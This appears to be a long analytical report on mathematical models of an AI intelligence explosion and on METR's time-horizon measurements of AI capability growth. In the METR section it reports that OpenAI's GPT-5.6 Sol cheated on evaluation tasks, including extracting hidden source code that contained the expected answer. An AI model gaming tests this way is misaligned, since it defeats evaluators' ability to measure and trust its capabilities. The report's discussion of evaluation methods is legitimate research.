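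In Kendiukhov's *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), AI grows exponentially until it matches its human engineers and hyperbolically after that. His illustrative example measures AI by computer speed, which doubles every 18 months, and sets the human level at a hundred times the speed of the machines of the time. AI reaches that level in ten years, and the singularity follows 2.2 years later. Each extra factor of ten in the human level lengthens the first stage by five years without changing the second. The highest estimate he cites for the brain's computing speed would lengthen the first stage to 40 years. He adds that the exponential stage can't show how AI will grow once it does the engineering, because a modeller can make almost any relationship fit today's growth rate by adjusting one constant.

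It's also unclear how fast progress would be at the moment of full automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that a single company's computers could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands of people it employs. If research labour suddenly grew a thousandfold, the production function with λ = 1.40 would make progress about 16,000 times faster. The 17-month calculation avoids this jump by starting from today's growth rate. Gradual automation would spread the jump over the preceding years, but such an implausibly large speedup is also a reason to doubt the equation. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, economists have tested such equations on growth of a few per cent a year. They may not work for enormous amounts of labour.

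### What could hold the loop back

The 17-month figure allows for ideas getting harder to find but assumes that nothing else slows progress. The most serious omission may be computing power, which researchers need to test their ideas. In this scenario, the supply of chips is fixed. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. Better algorithms don't help by themselves, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. If researchers can instead learn what they need from small experiments, the fixed supply of chips limits progress much less. Nobody outside the companies has the data to tell which is true.

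*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post on LessWrong, gives a sense of how strong the limit could be. It uses a standard economic formula in which a parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace another. If labour L and computing K have equal weight, the speed of progress is proportional to

(½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ goes to zero as L grows, so even unlimited labour can speed up progress only by a factor of 2^(−1/ρ). Any such cap rules out a blow-up date. At ρ = −0.2 the cap is 32, close to the roughly 30 that the post reports. At ρ = −0.4 it is less than 6, so a tenfold speed-up is impossible. At ρ = −0.1 it is 1,024, which would hardly matter for decades' worth of progress. The post quotes the research group Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

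Computing power also matters because software is only part of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a simulation of the same loop, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing, and then holds computing constant. Software would then have to improve twice as fast to keep AI progress at its present pace, and a tenfold acceleration in software would speed up AI progress about fivefold.

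Training data might also run short. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. AI systems can generate their own practice material and check the answers in mathematics and programming, but in biology the answers come from slower and more expensive experiments. Some research tasks may also remain hard to automate for a long time. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which sufficiently rapid automation of both software and hardware research overcomes this problem, but there is no data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

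Finally, some steps take time however many researchers there are. The largest training runs can last three months or more. At the end of the 17 months, the equation has software doubling in less than two weeks. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such delays would slow progress. (Their effect on the blow-up date, which is larger than one might expect, comes up again below.)

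### Progress in random jumps

Even if there were no obstacles and r were known exactly, the date would still be uncertain, because nobody can predict exactly when discoveries will happen. Li, Gao and colleagues calculate this uncertainty in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, an October 2026 preprint. They keep the feedback in Chan and colleagues' equation but replace smooth growth with separate improvements that arrive at random times. Each improvement multiplies A by the same factor, and improvements arrive at an average rate proportional to A^ε. They stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not empirical forecasts.

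If each improvement doubles the quality of the software and ε = 0.39, the average wait is 4.5 months for the first improvement, 3.4 for the second and 2.6 for the third. The average waits for the whole series add up to 19.0 months. The actual waits vary widely because each has a standard deviation as large as its mean. The 5% to 95% range for the blow-up is 9.7 to 31.9 months after full automation. The table gives the results for other sizes of improvement, all with the same initial growth rate.

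| Each improvement raises A by | Mean time to blow-up (months) | 5% to 95% range | Chance within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Lucky and unlucky waits mostly cancel out over many small improvements, but a single long wait can delay everything when progress depends on a few large ones. Nobody knows which row is closest to real AI research, and Li and colleagues say that their improvement size has no direct counterpart in the data. They also prove that, for a given average date, improvements of equal size give the narrowest distribution of dates. A realistic mixture of small advances and rare breakthroughs would therefore make the date less predictable than equal steps with the same average date.

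In this model, as in the smooth equation, the blow-up is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, so randomness doesn't affect whether it happens.

As the blow-up approaches, the forecast becomes more accurate in months but not as a proportion of the time remaining, because after any improvement the process is the same as it was at the start, only faster. After nine doublings, the average wait for the next one has fallen from 4.5 months to 0.4, and the mean time remaining has fallen from 19.0 months to 1.7, with a 5% to 95% range of 0.85 to 2.8 months. Both at the start and after nine doublings, the range runs from about half the mean to about 1.7 times the mean.

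The blow-up date is hard to predict because most of the uncertainty comes from the next few waits between improvements, which are the longest. The next wait alone accounts for 42% of the variance in the date. Once it is over, the following wait is the longest of those left and accounts for the same share of the remaining variance. An observer also learns nothing from waiting. If four months pass without an improvement, the expected time remaining is still 19.0 months, so the predicted date is now four months later. When the improvement arrives, the expected time drops to 14.5 months.

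Anyone who wanted a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month project before the blow-up would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. In the example, it is already down to 4.5 months at full automation, so the project would have to start before then.

### When r is uncertain

The results so far assume that r is known, but Chan and colleagues give a 90% interval for it of 0.727 to 2.094. Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution to this interval, keep β at 1.01 and apply the smooth equation. This gives a 74.3% chance that r is above 1, which leaves about a one in four chance that full automation never leads to a blow-up.

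If r is above 1, uncertainty about r has little effect on the median wait, which is 17.3 months, but it makes long waits more likely. The chance of waiting more than five years is 15.0%, and of waiting more than ten years, 7.4%. The mean wait is infinite.

The mean wait is infinite, even though the median is less than a year and a half and the blow-up is certain to come whenever r is above 1. This is because the formula for the wait divides by ε. Values of ε between 0.01 and 0.02 are about half as likely as values between 0.02 and 0.04, because the interval is half as wide, but they lead to waits twice as long. Both intervals therefore add about the same amount to the average, as does the interval from 0.005 to 0.01 and each one after it, halving every time. There are infinitely many of these intervals, so the average is infinite even though very long waits are unlikely.

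If r might be close to 1, doubling an already long horizon only halves the chance that the explosion still hasn't happened. The chance of a long wait caused by bad luck with discoveries falls much faster, exponentially with the length of the wait. Bad luck can easily delay an explosion by months, but only an r close to 1 is likely to delay it by decades. Because long waits remain this likely, forecasters who accept this model can give a median date but not an average one, as with a random walk whose drift might be zero.

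The shape of the tail depends only on some probability lying close to r = 1, but the percentages also depend on other assumptions, including the log-normal distribution and the use of only one of Ho and Whitfill's three intervals. Li and colleagues say that their calculation does not validate that interval. In reality, physical limits would stop growth long before an explosion with r barely above 1 could begin.

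The companies doing the research could also change the exponent by moving some of their automated researchers from improving AI to checking its safety. If they always kept half of them on safety, the smooth equation would still blow up, but it would take 2.6 times as long. If the share on safety grew with A, reaching 47% when A was ten times its starting value and 85% when it was a thousand times, Li and colleagues find that growth would become exponential and have no blow-up date.

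### How soon anyone could tell

Li and colleagues test whether forecasters could wait and see if progress is accelerating, under conditions that strongly favour the observer. The observer sees every improvement, knows exactly when each one arrived and knows the initial rate. Either improvements keep arriving at that rate, or the rate rises with each one by an amount the observer also knows. The table shows how many improvements the observer must see to decide between these possibilities with at most a 5% chance of error either way, and how long is then left on average if progress is accelerating.

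| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements needed | Mean time of decision (months) | Mean time left (months) | 5% to 95% range of time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 10.8 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 | 4.4 to 6.9 |
| 100% (doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 to 2.8 |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.64 |

With twofold improvements, the observer can decide after about 17 months. By then, progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start, and less than two months remain on average. The similarity between the 17 months and the median of 17.3 months given earlier is a coincidence. With tenfold improvements, the observer has little more than a week left.

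Evidence builds up slowly because the early waits between improvements are almost the same in both cases. The gap between the two rates widens with each improvement, and for small improvements the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of their number. If each improvement speeds up progress half as much, the observer needs about 1.6 times as many. Many small steps are still the best case for the observer, since 130 of them take less than seven months and most of the time still remains.

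Li and colleagues think, but have not proved, that a real observer, who wouldn't know the initial rate, would need about 1.6 times as many improvements to detect an acceleration. If the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no fixed number would be enough. It is also hard to know what to count. The day after OpenAI released its 722 mathematical papers, it withdrew three because of a sign error, and the papers belong to only 372 families of related results. Companies have information that the model leaves out, such as how much of their research AI already does, and this might reveal an acceleration sooner.

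### Faster than any exponential, with no blow-up date

A forecaster who detected acceleration still could not conclude that there was a blow-up date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this conclusion depends on choosing a power of A for the equation.

Ord writes r for the whole power to which A is raised, so his r is 1 + λ − β, or 1 + ε. For Chan and colleagues' estimates, the two definitions give almost the same number, 1.39, because β is close to 1. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r would be 2 by their definition and 1.3 by Ord's. The threshold is 1 under both definitions.

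Ord considers any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), where f is always positive. When growth is at speed f(A), a small increase dA takes a time dA/f(A). Adding up all the increases from today's level, A₀, to infinity gives the blow-up date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this sum is finite, growth blows up, and if it is infinite, growth never does. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. When f(A) is a power of A, any power above 1 satisfies it. But consider

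dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But A stays finite at every date, because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which also rises without limit. The solution is the double exponential A = A₀^(e^t). If A starts at 10, it is about 500 after one unit of time, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

Growth might follow this equation if A were the number of automated researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A, perhaps because they learned a little from one another. Kendiukhov found the same result for logarithmic returns. Kurzweil preferred this equation because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

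The double-exponential curve from the start of the report obeys an equation of this kind. At the start, its growth rate is 10% a year and rises by 0.2% for each 1% increase in the quantity. A forecaster who assumes a power law would take ε to be 0.2, and the blow-up formula would give 1/(0.2 × 0.1), or 50 years. Thirty years later, growth has risen to 18% a year, but the apparent ε has fallen to 0.11, and the formula again gives 50 years. The formula gives the same answer at every point on the curve, so the predicted blow-up never gets closer, even though each forecast is based on accurate measurements of real acceleration.

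Ord concludes that measurements over a limited range cannot confirm or rule out a blow-up without strong assumptions about the equation. He still counts acceleration as some evidence for a blow-up, and recommends checking whether the acceleration is weakening. This check would have exposed the error in this example.

The choice of measure for A can also matter. Ord points out that the average time between an AI system's mistakes goes to infinity if the system stops making them. The measure would then have a real blow-up date, but this would only mean that the system had become perfectly reliable at a particular set of tasks.

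### The time it takes to go round the loop

Ord considers logarithmic returns a fairly narrow special case. His objection to blow-up dates becomes much broader once he accounts for the time each round of self-improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. In each round, an AI system has to make a discovery, someone or something has to build it into a new system, and the new system has to start work.

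If the generation time is fixed, A can't blow up, as Bellina and colleagues found for models that move in steps. Only a finite number of rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount to A. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but can't go below some minimum. Ord adds that a blow-up is possible if the rounds get shorter fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. For example, rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit.

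Li and colleagues prove a related result for a smooth equation with a delay. In this equation, the research workforce depends on the software as it was D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software as it is now. During the first D months, past software already determines the size of the workforce, so A can grow only by a finite amount. The same holds for each later period of D months. Any fixed delay, even one day, therefore removes the blow-up date, whatever the value of r.

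Growth with such a delay can still be very fast. With r = 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that was a thousand times better than at the start would be about a million times better 6.4 months later, and about a trillion times better after another 6.4 months. The proof requires all of the feedback to pass through the delay, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements take effect immediately.

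A model with a fixed delay may underestimate how fast the loop can run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so AI could keep shortening them. Ord agrees that the rounds could get much shorter but thinks their length is highly unlikely to approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are only a small part of what makes a system better. Training a new model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades.

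He therefore expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Human researchers first produce exponential growth. As AI takes over and the rounds get shorter, growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and finally it levels off. A hyperbola might fit the accelerating phase well, but its blow-up date would fall in a later phase, when growth no longer followed the hyperbola.

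How much this matters depends on what the forecaster is trying to date. Ord describes an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of their own computers, then one year, then six months, and reach infinite speed after four years. Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 46.5 months, but after that speed doubles once a month for as long as growth continues. The computers become a thousand times faster after 51.5 months instead of 48 and a billion times faster after 71.5 months instead of 48, but they never reach infinite speed.

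## What measurements of AI progress from 2019 to 2026 allow

Forecasting models in which AI speeds up its own development need a starting growth rate, and most tests of AI are bad at supplying one. A test scored out of 100% stops measuring progress once AI systems approach full marks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, avoids this problem by measuring the length of the tasks that a system can complete. This length, called the time horizon, has no built-in maximum, and METR's record of it goes back to a system released in 2019.

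### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to do self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task, or an expert's estimate if nobody has a usable time. AI models then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and METR counts every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models tend to pass the short tasks and fail the long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to each model's results. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives a formula for the chance of success on a task of length t, which simplifies to

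p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes and the 50% horizon is about 12 hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of just over two hours, and of the tasks of about that length, it passed a third on every attempt, failed a third on every attempt and had mixed results on the rest.

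### One record, several doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new horizons measured on 228 tasks instead of 170. The table gives the doubling times for both task sets, with 95% ranges where METR reported them.

| Models released | 170 tasks | 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

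The growth rate more than doubles from the top row to the bottom row, though the rows differ only in their start date. Because the periods overlap, the steady fall in doubling time is weaker evidence of ever faster growth than it seems. A single speed-up in early 2024 would produce the same pattern, because the longer periods mix slower years with faster ones.

Changing the tasks also changed the measured rate of growth. On the new set, the estimated time horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made estimated growth since 2023 about 20% faster without any new model. The estimate for growth since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models. More recent accounts put the doubling time at about four months, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable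 Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error in the human times as large as the typical difference between testers could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the growth rate. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger testers, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

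The forum discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses that of the human testers. Claude had almost caught up with the testers, so its horizon came out at 444 billion minutes. If better-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 would be 36 minutes. Yet this assumption moved the projected date for matching humans only from early to late 2026.

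### Running out of long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. No task takes longer than 30 hours. By February 2026, METR (2026) considered the enlarged set nearly saturated. Any forecast that extrapolates from these measurements starts from the latest models, whose horizons are now the least certain in the record.

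The time horizon measured for Claude Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's estimate is 12 hours, but it falls to just over seven if METR counts only its private tasks, which make up most of the set. Almost all of the drop comes from a handful of public tasks on which the model did well. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained the model on those tasks, and Anthropic said it had not.

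A model's estimated horizon can also fall when its results improve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it had really failed, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it has little data on long tasks to correct this.

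METR fixed a related mistake on 3 March 2026. Its fitting method included a penalty on steep curves that was stronger than METR intended and made the curves slightly too flat. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or 42 days of progress at 131 days per doubling. In a record that spans six doublings, cutting the last value by 20% and leaving the first unchanged also makes the doubling time about 6% longer.

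In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
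| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these measurements robust. The middle row has such a wide range because excluding attempts that involved cheating also removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks.

METR's newest results, from 20 November, include longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, they found that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but that models performed less well on work that needs judgment. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

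### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict when the 50% horizon will reach a working year, or 2,000 hours. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 is a 125-fold increase, or 6.97 doublings, so the wait is 6.97 times the doubling time.

| Rate since | Doubling time | Wait | Date, counting from April 2026 |
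| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 1,369 days | December 2029 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 911 days | September 2028 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 617 days | December 2027 |

The starting value is uncertain too, with a range from 8.5 to 55 hours. At 131 days per doubling, this range gives a wait of between about 680 and 1,030 days. Varying the doubling time instead, from 107 to 161 days, gives a wait of between about 745 and 1,120 days. Each of these ranges is about a year wide. Neither accounts for the choice of first year, which makes a difference of about two years.

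METR's value of 16 hours is a lower bound, so the waits are too long if the true horizon was higher. The three rates are from January, before the March correction, which would make the waits slightly longer. Starting from GPT-5.6 Sol would give a wait of 977 days if cheating counts as failure, 630 if it is excluded and fewer than 378 if it counts as success. With cheating excluded, the range for the model's horizon extends to 11,400 hours, so the data can't rule out that the model had already passed the threshold.

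Nobody could confirm at present that an AI system had reached a 2,000-hour horizon, because a 2,000-hour task is about 67 times as long as the longest task in the set used for these rates. Reaching that horizon would mean that the system had an even chance of completing a self-contained, automatically scored software project that would take a skilled newcomer a year. That wouldn't be a singularity. It might help to bring about Good's intelligence explosion or Clark's flood of results that people can't absorb, but the horizon doesn't measure either of them.

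### Rival curves for the same years

The example assumes that one of the three rates will continue, but researchers disagree about whether any constant rate describes the record. METR fits a steady exponential. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes a structural break in April 2024. Orban's *Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes that progress keeps accelerating. Ge, Bastani and Bastani think progress may be about to level off (*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, 2026).

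| Reading | Data | Method | Parameters | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady exponential | METR's record-setting models since 2019 | Straight line through the logarithm of the horizon | 2 | R² of 0.98 |
| One break | Best score on Epoch's index, to December 2025 | Straight line that changes slope once | 4 | 90% faster after April 2024 |
| Continuing acceleration | Simulated series | Test for a positive third derivative | none fitted to AI data | Detects 85% to 95% of simulated cases |
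| One S-curve | 15 record-setting models, 2019 to November 2025 | Logistic curve | 3 | Inflection in June 2025 |
| Two S-curves multiplied | The same 15 models | Separate curves for basic ability and reasoning | 6 | Inflections in November 2024 and June 2026 |

The steady exponential has the fewest parameters, and its R² means that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. But horizons grew from seconds to hours over this period, and a line will fit almost any steadily rising curve well over such a range, even one whose doubling time halves along the way. METR also found that an exponential fitted better than a hyperbola, but that test used models released up to March 2025, so it included little more than a year of the faster growth.

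A closely related measure, the length of task that models can do without first writing out their reasoning, has already departed from its exponential trend. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers expected this time horizon to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts it at around 30 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. That is about three years ahead of the forecast, and only five months after the forecast's data ended. This one model could be an outlier, and the estimate relies on tests with few long tasks.

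### A break in 2024

Epoch's result comes from its Capabilities Index, the measure that Merrill and colleagues used to rank language models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model m a capability C and each test b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit can compare an old model with a new one even if they have no test in common. The equation doesn't include dates, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

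Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 0.67, and they describe the increase as linear. Their table of capabilities looks less regular. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a capability of 1.60. GPT-4o, released 14 months later, has 1.77, and GPT-5, released 15 months after that, has 2.65. The second gain was about five times as large as the first. Comparing only these three models exaggerates the acceleration, because GPT-4 was an unusually big advance, which makes any period that starts with it look slow. Even so, the table fits Epoch's finding that growth sped up in spring 2024.

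A line with a break always fits at least as well as a straight line because it has two more parameters, and Epoch chose April 2024 as the date of the break after seeing the data. A better reason to think the change was real is that OpenAI released the first model trained to reason step by step at about that time, in September 2024. The release still came a few months after the estimated break, which shows how roughly such data can date a break.

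The change in growth rate brings the predicted date closer but doesn't make it more certain. If the rate nearly doubled once for reasons that nobody had built into the trend, it could change again, and we have only a couple of years of data at the faster rate.

### Is growth still accelerating?

Orban's *Jolting Technologies* makes the boldest claim about the shape of progress and has the least data behind it. Orban defines a "jolt" as a positive third derivative, meaning that a capability's acceleration is increasing. He built a detector and tested it on simulated data, where it found between 85% and 95% of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the noise. He acknowledges that he has not yet tested it on real AI data.

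The definition also doesn't distinguish steady exponential growth from anything faster, because an ordinary exponential, e^(kt), has the third derivative k³e^(kt), which is always positive. Orban partly recognises this when he notes that a positive third derivative isn't enough to make doubling times shrink. A better test would use another quantity in his paper, the third derivative times the capability, divided by the product of the first and second derivatives. This ratio is exactly 1 for any exponential with a baseline of zero, whatever its rate, and above 1 for a hyperbola. But estimating a third derivative from a dozen noisy measurements would be hopeless, so this test would have to wait for much better data.

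Stronger evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 with access to internal data and unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's main finding that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI's help with research caused most of the speedup, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the reason.

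If growth in the frontier horizon sped up by the same factor from its rate since 2024, the horizon would double every 47 days, and the seven doublings to a working year would take 325 days instead of 617. One company's index is limited evidence for such a large change. METR put the plausible range for the speed-up at 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the work because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

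Another objection, from the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from catching up with its rivals. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while without speeding up the frontier itself. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

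The predicted date also depends on whether the rate of progress has changed or the level has jumped. A jump brings the date forward once, by however many doublings it was worth, while a faster rate shortens every doubling still to come. The two are easy to confuse when there are only a few models after the change. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that public models alone could support the view that Mythos was a single leap, with equally fast progress before and after it, but thinks that Anthropic's unreleased models have ruled this out.

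### Or is it about to level off?

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and found that growth had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27 against the measured horizons, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. They concede that the two fits aren't strictly comparable, because they chose their curve to minimise this error, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons.

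These two ways of scoring weight errors very differently. An error of 10% on a 170-minute horizon is 17 minutes, which adds 289 to a score in squared minutes. An error of 50% on GPT-4's horizon of about five minutes adds only about 6. The squared-minutes score therefore depends almost entirely on the latest few models, whereas METR's method gives a 10% error the same weight for every model. Neither method is wrong, but with 15 models the choice between them can determine which curve fits best.

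The single S-curve puts the inflection in June 2025, when the best models had horizons of around 100 minutes. The inflection comes at half the ceiling, so the ceiling would be around three and a half hours. Ge and colleagues dated their paper 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours even after the March correction. Its horizon is still above that ceiling using only the private tasks, or at the bottom of the 95% range.

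Their second model has held up better. It multiplies one S-curve for a language model's basic ability by another for its reasoning. According to the model, basic ability has slowed since late 2024, and reasoning then drove growth until its own predicted inflection in June 2026. METR's November results are evidence against a sudden slowdown after that date, at least on tasks that a computer can check, but they don't rule out a gradual one. The measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol, from the month of the predicted inflection, aren't evidence for or against a slowdown.

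Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves can look exponential for a long time before it flattens. In the simplified version they analyse, all the curves are equally steep and reach their inflection points one after another. The overall growth rate drops each time a curve flattens, so doubling times should get longer on the way to the ceiling. METR's doubling times have instead got shorter. Reasoning could have produced a faster rise if its curve was steeper. The six-parameter model allows this, but six parameters are a lot to fit to data from 15 AI models. There is still good support for the paper's modest conclusion that confidence in continued exponential growth is fragile, though such growth remains plausible.

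METR doesn't fit a logistic curve, because no one can determine the ceiling from data collected before growth slows. This is a reason to distrust any particular logistic curve, but it doesn't make it more likely that there is no ceiling.

### Whether the index and the horizon agree

The two main measures look as if they confirm each other. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability predicts its horizon fairly well, with an R² of 0.85, through the formula

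horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to an exponential in hours, and a steeper line to a shorter doubling time. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon grows 7.6-fold annually and doubles about every four months. (The main text of their paper says five, which is what the lower end of their range gives.)

The measures also agree about the break. By a rule of thumb Naam mentions, five points on Epoch's published index, which uses larger units, correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. After April 2024, the index rose by about 15 points a year, which implies that the horizon doubled every four months. Before the break, it rose by about 8 points a year, which implies a doubling time of seven and a half months, close to METR's original figure of seven months for 2019 to 2025.

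The agreement between the index and METR's horizons is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be. Researchers derived both conversion rules from METR's horizons, so the average rates match partly by construction. The index and the horizons also cover many of the same models, and both lean towards questions with a definite answer. Any two measures that rise over time will correlate strongly, whether or not they speed up together. The agreement does make it unlikely that the break is an artifact of METR's choice of tasks, but we can't infer from it that AI has improved at the same rate in work that neither measure covers.

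Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale like that of temperature, where a degree is the same size everywhere. A test can show that one model is better than another, but not that the gap between them is twice as big as an earlier gap. Claims of exponential growth or acceleration depend on comparing the sizes of such gaps, so it is unclear whether "faster" has a fixed meaning here.

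Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to fit a flexible curve relating the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

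If an AI's ability rose at a steady pace, it would cross that flat stretch quickly, and its horizon would seem to accelerate. METR's record crosses the stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of an hour in February 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the tasks. The tasks probably don't explain all of it, because the horizon also grew quickly beyond the flat stretch. Less than a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, a doubling about every 97 days. Counting only the private tasks gives about 120 days, which is still much faster than the long-run rate.

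Every scale keeps the models in the same order, so rescaling a measure doesn't change when a model passes a given threshold. But it changes which curve looks straight, and that is the curve a forecaster extends. A forecaster who plots Fithian's difficulty and one who plots the logarithm of hours could agree about every past model and still predict different dates for a 2,000-hour horizon.

### Outside the tests

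METR's critics doubt that its tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and objects that the human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group. In January, in notes on the method's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the original METR study's main authors wrote that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

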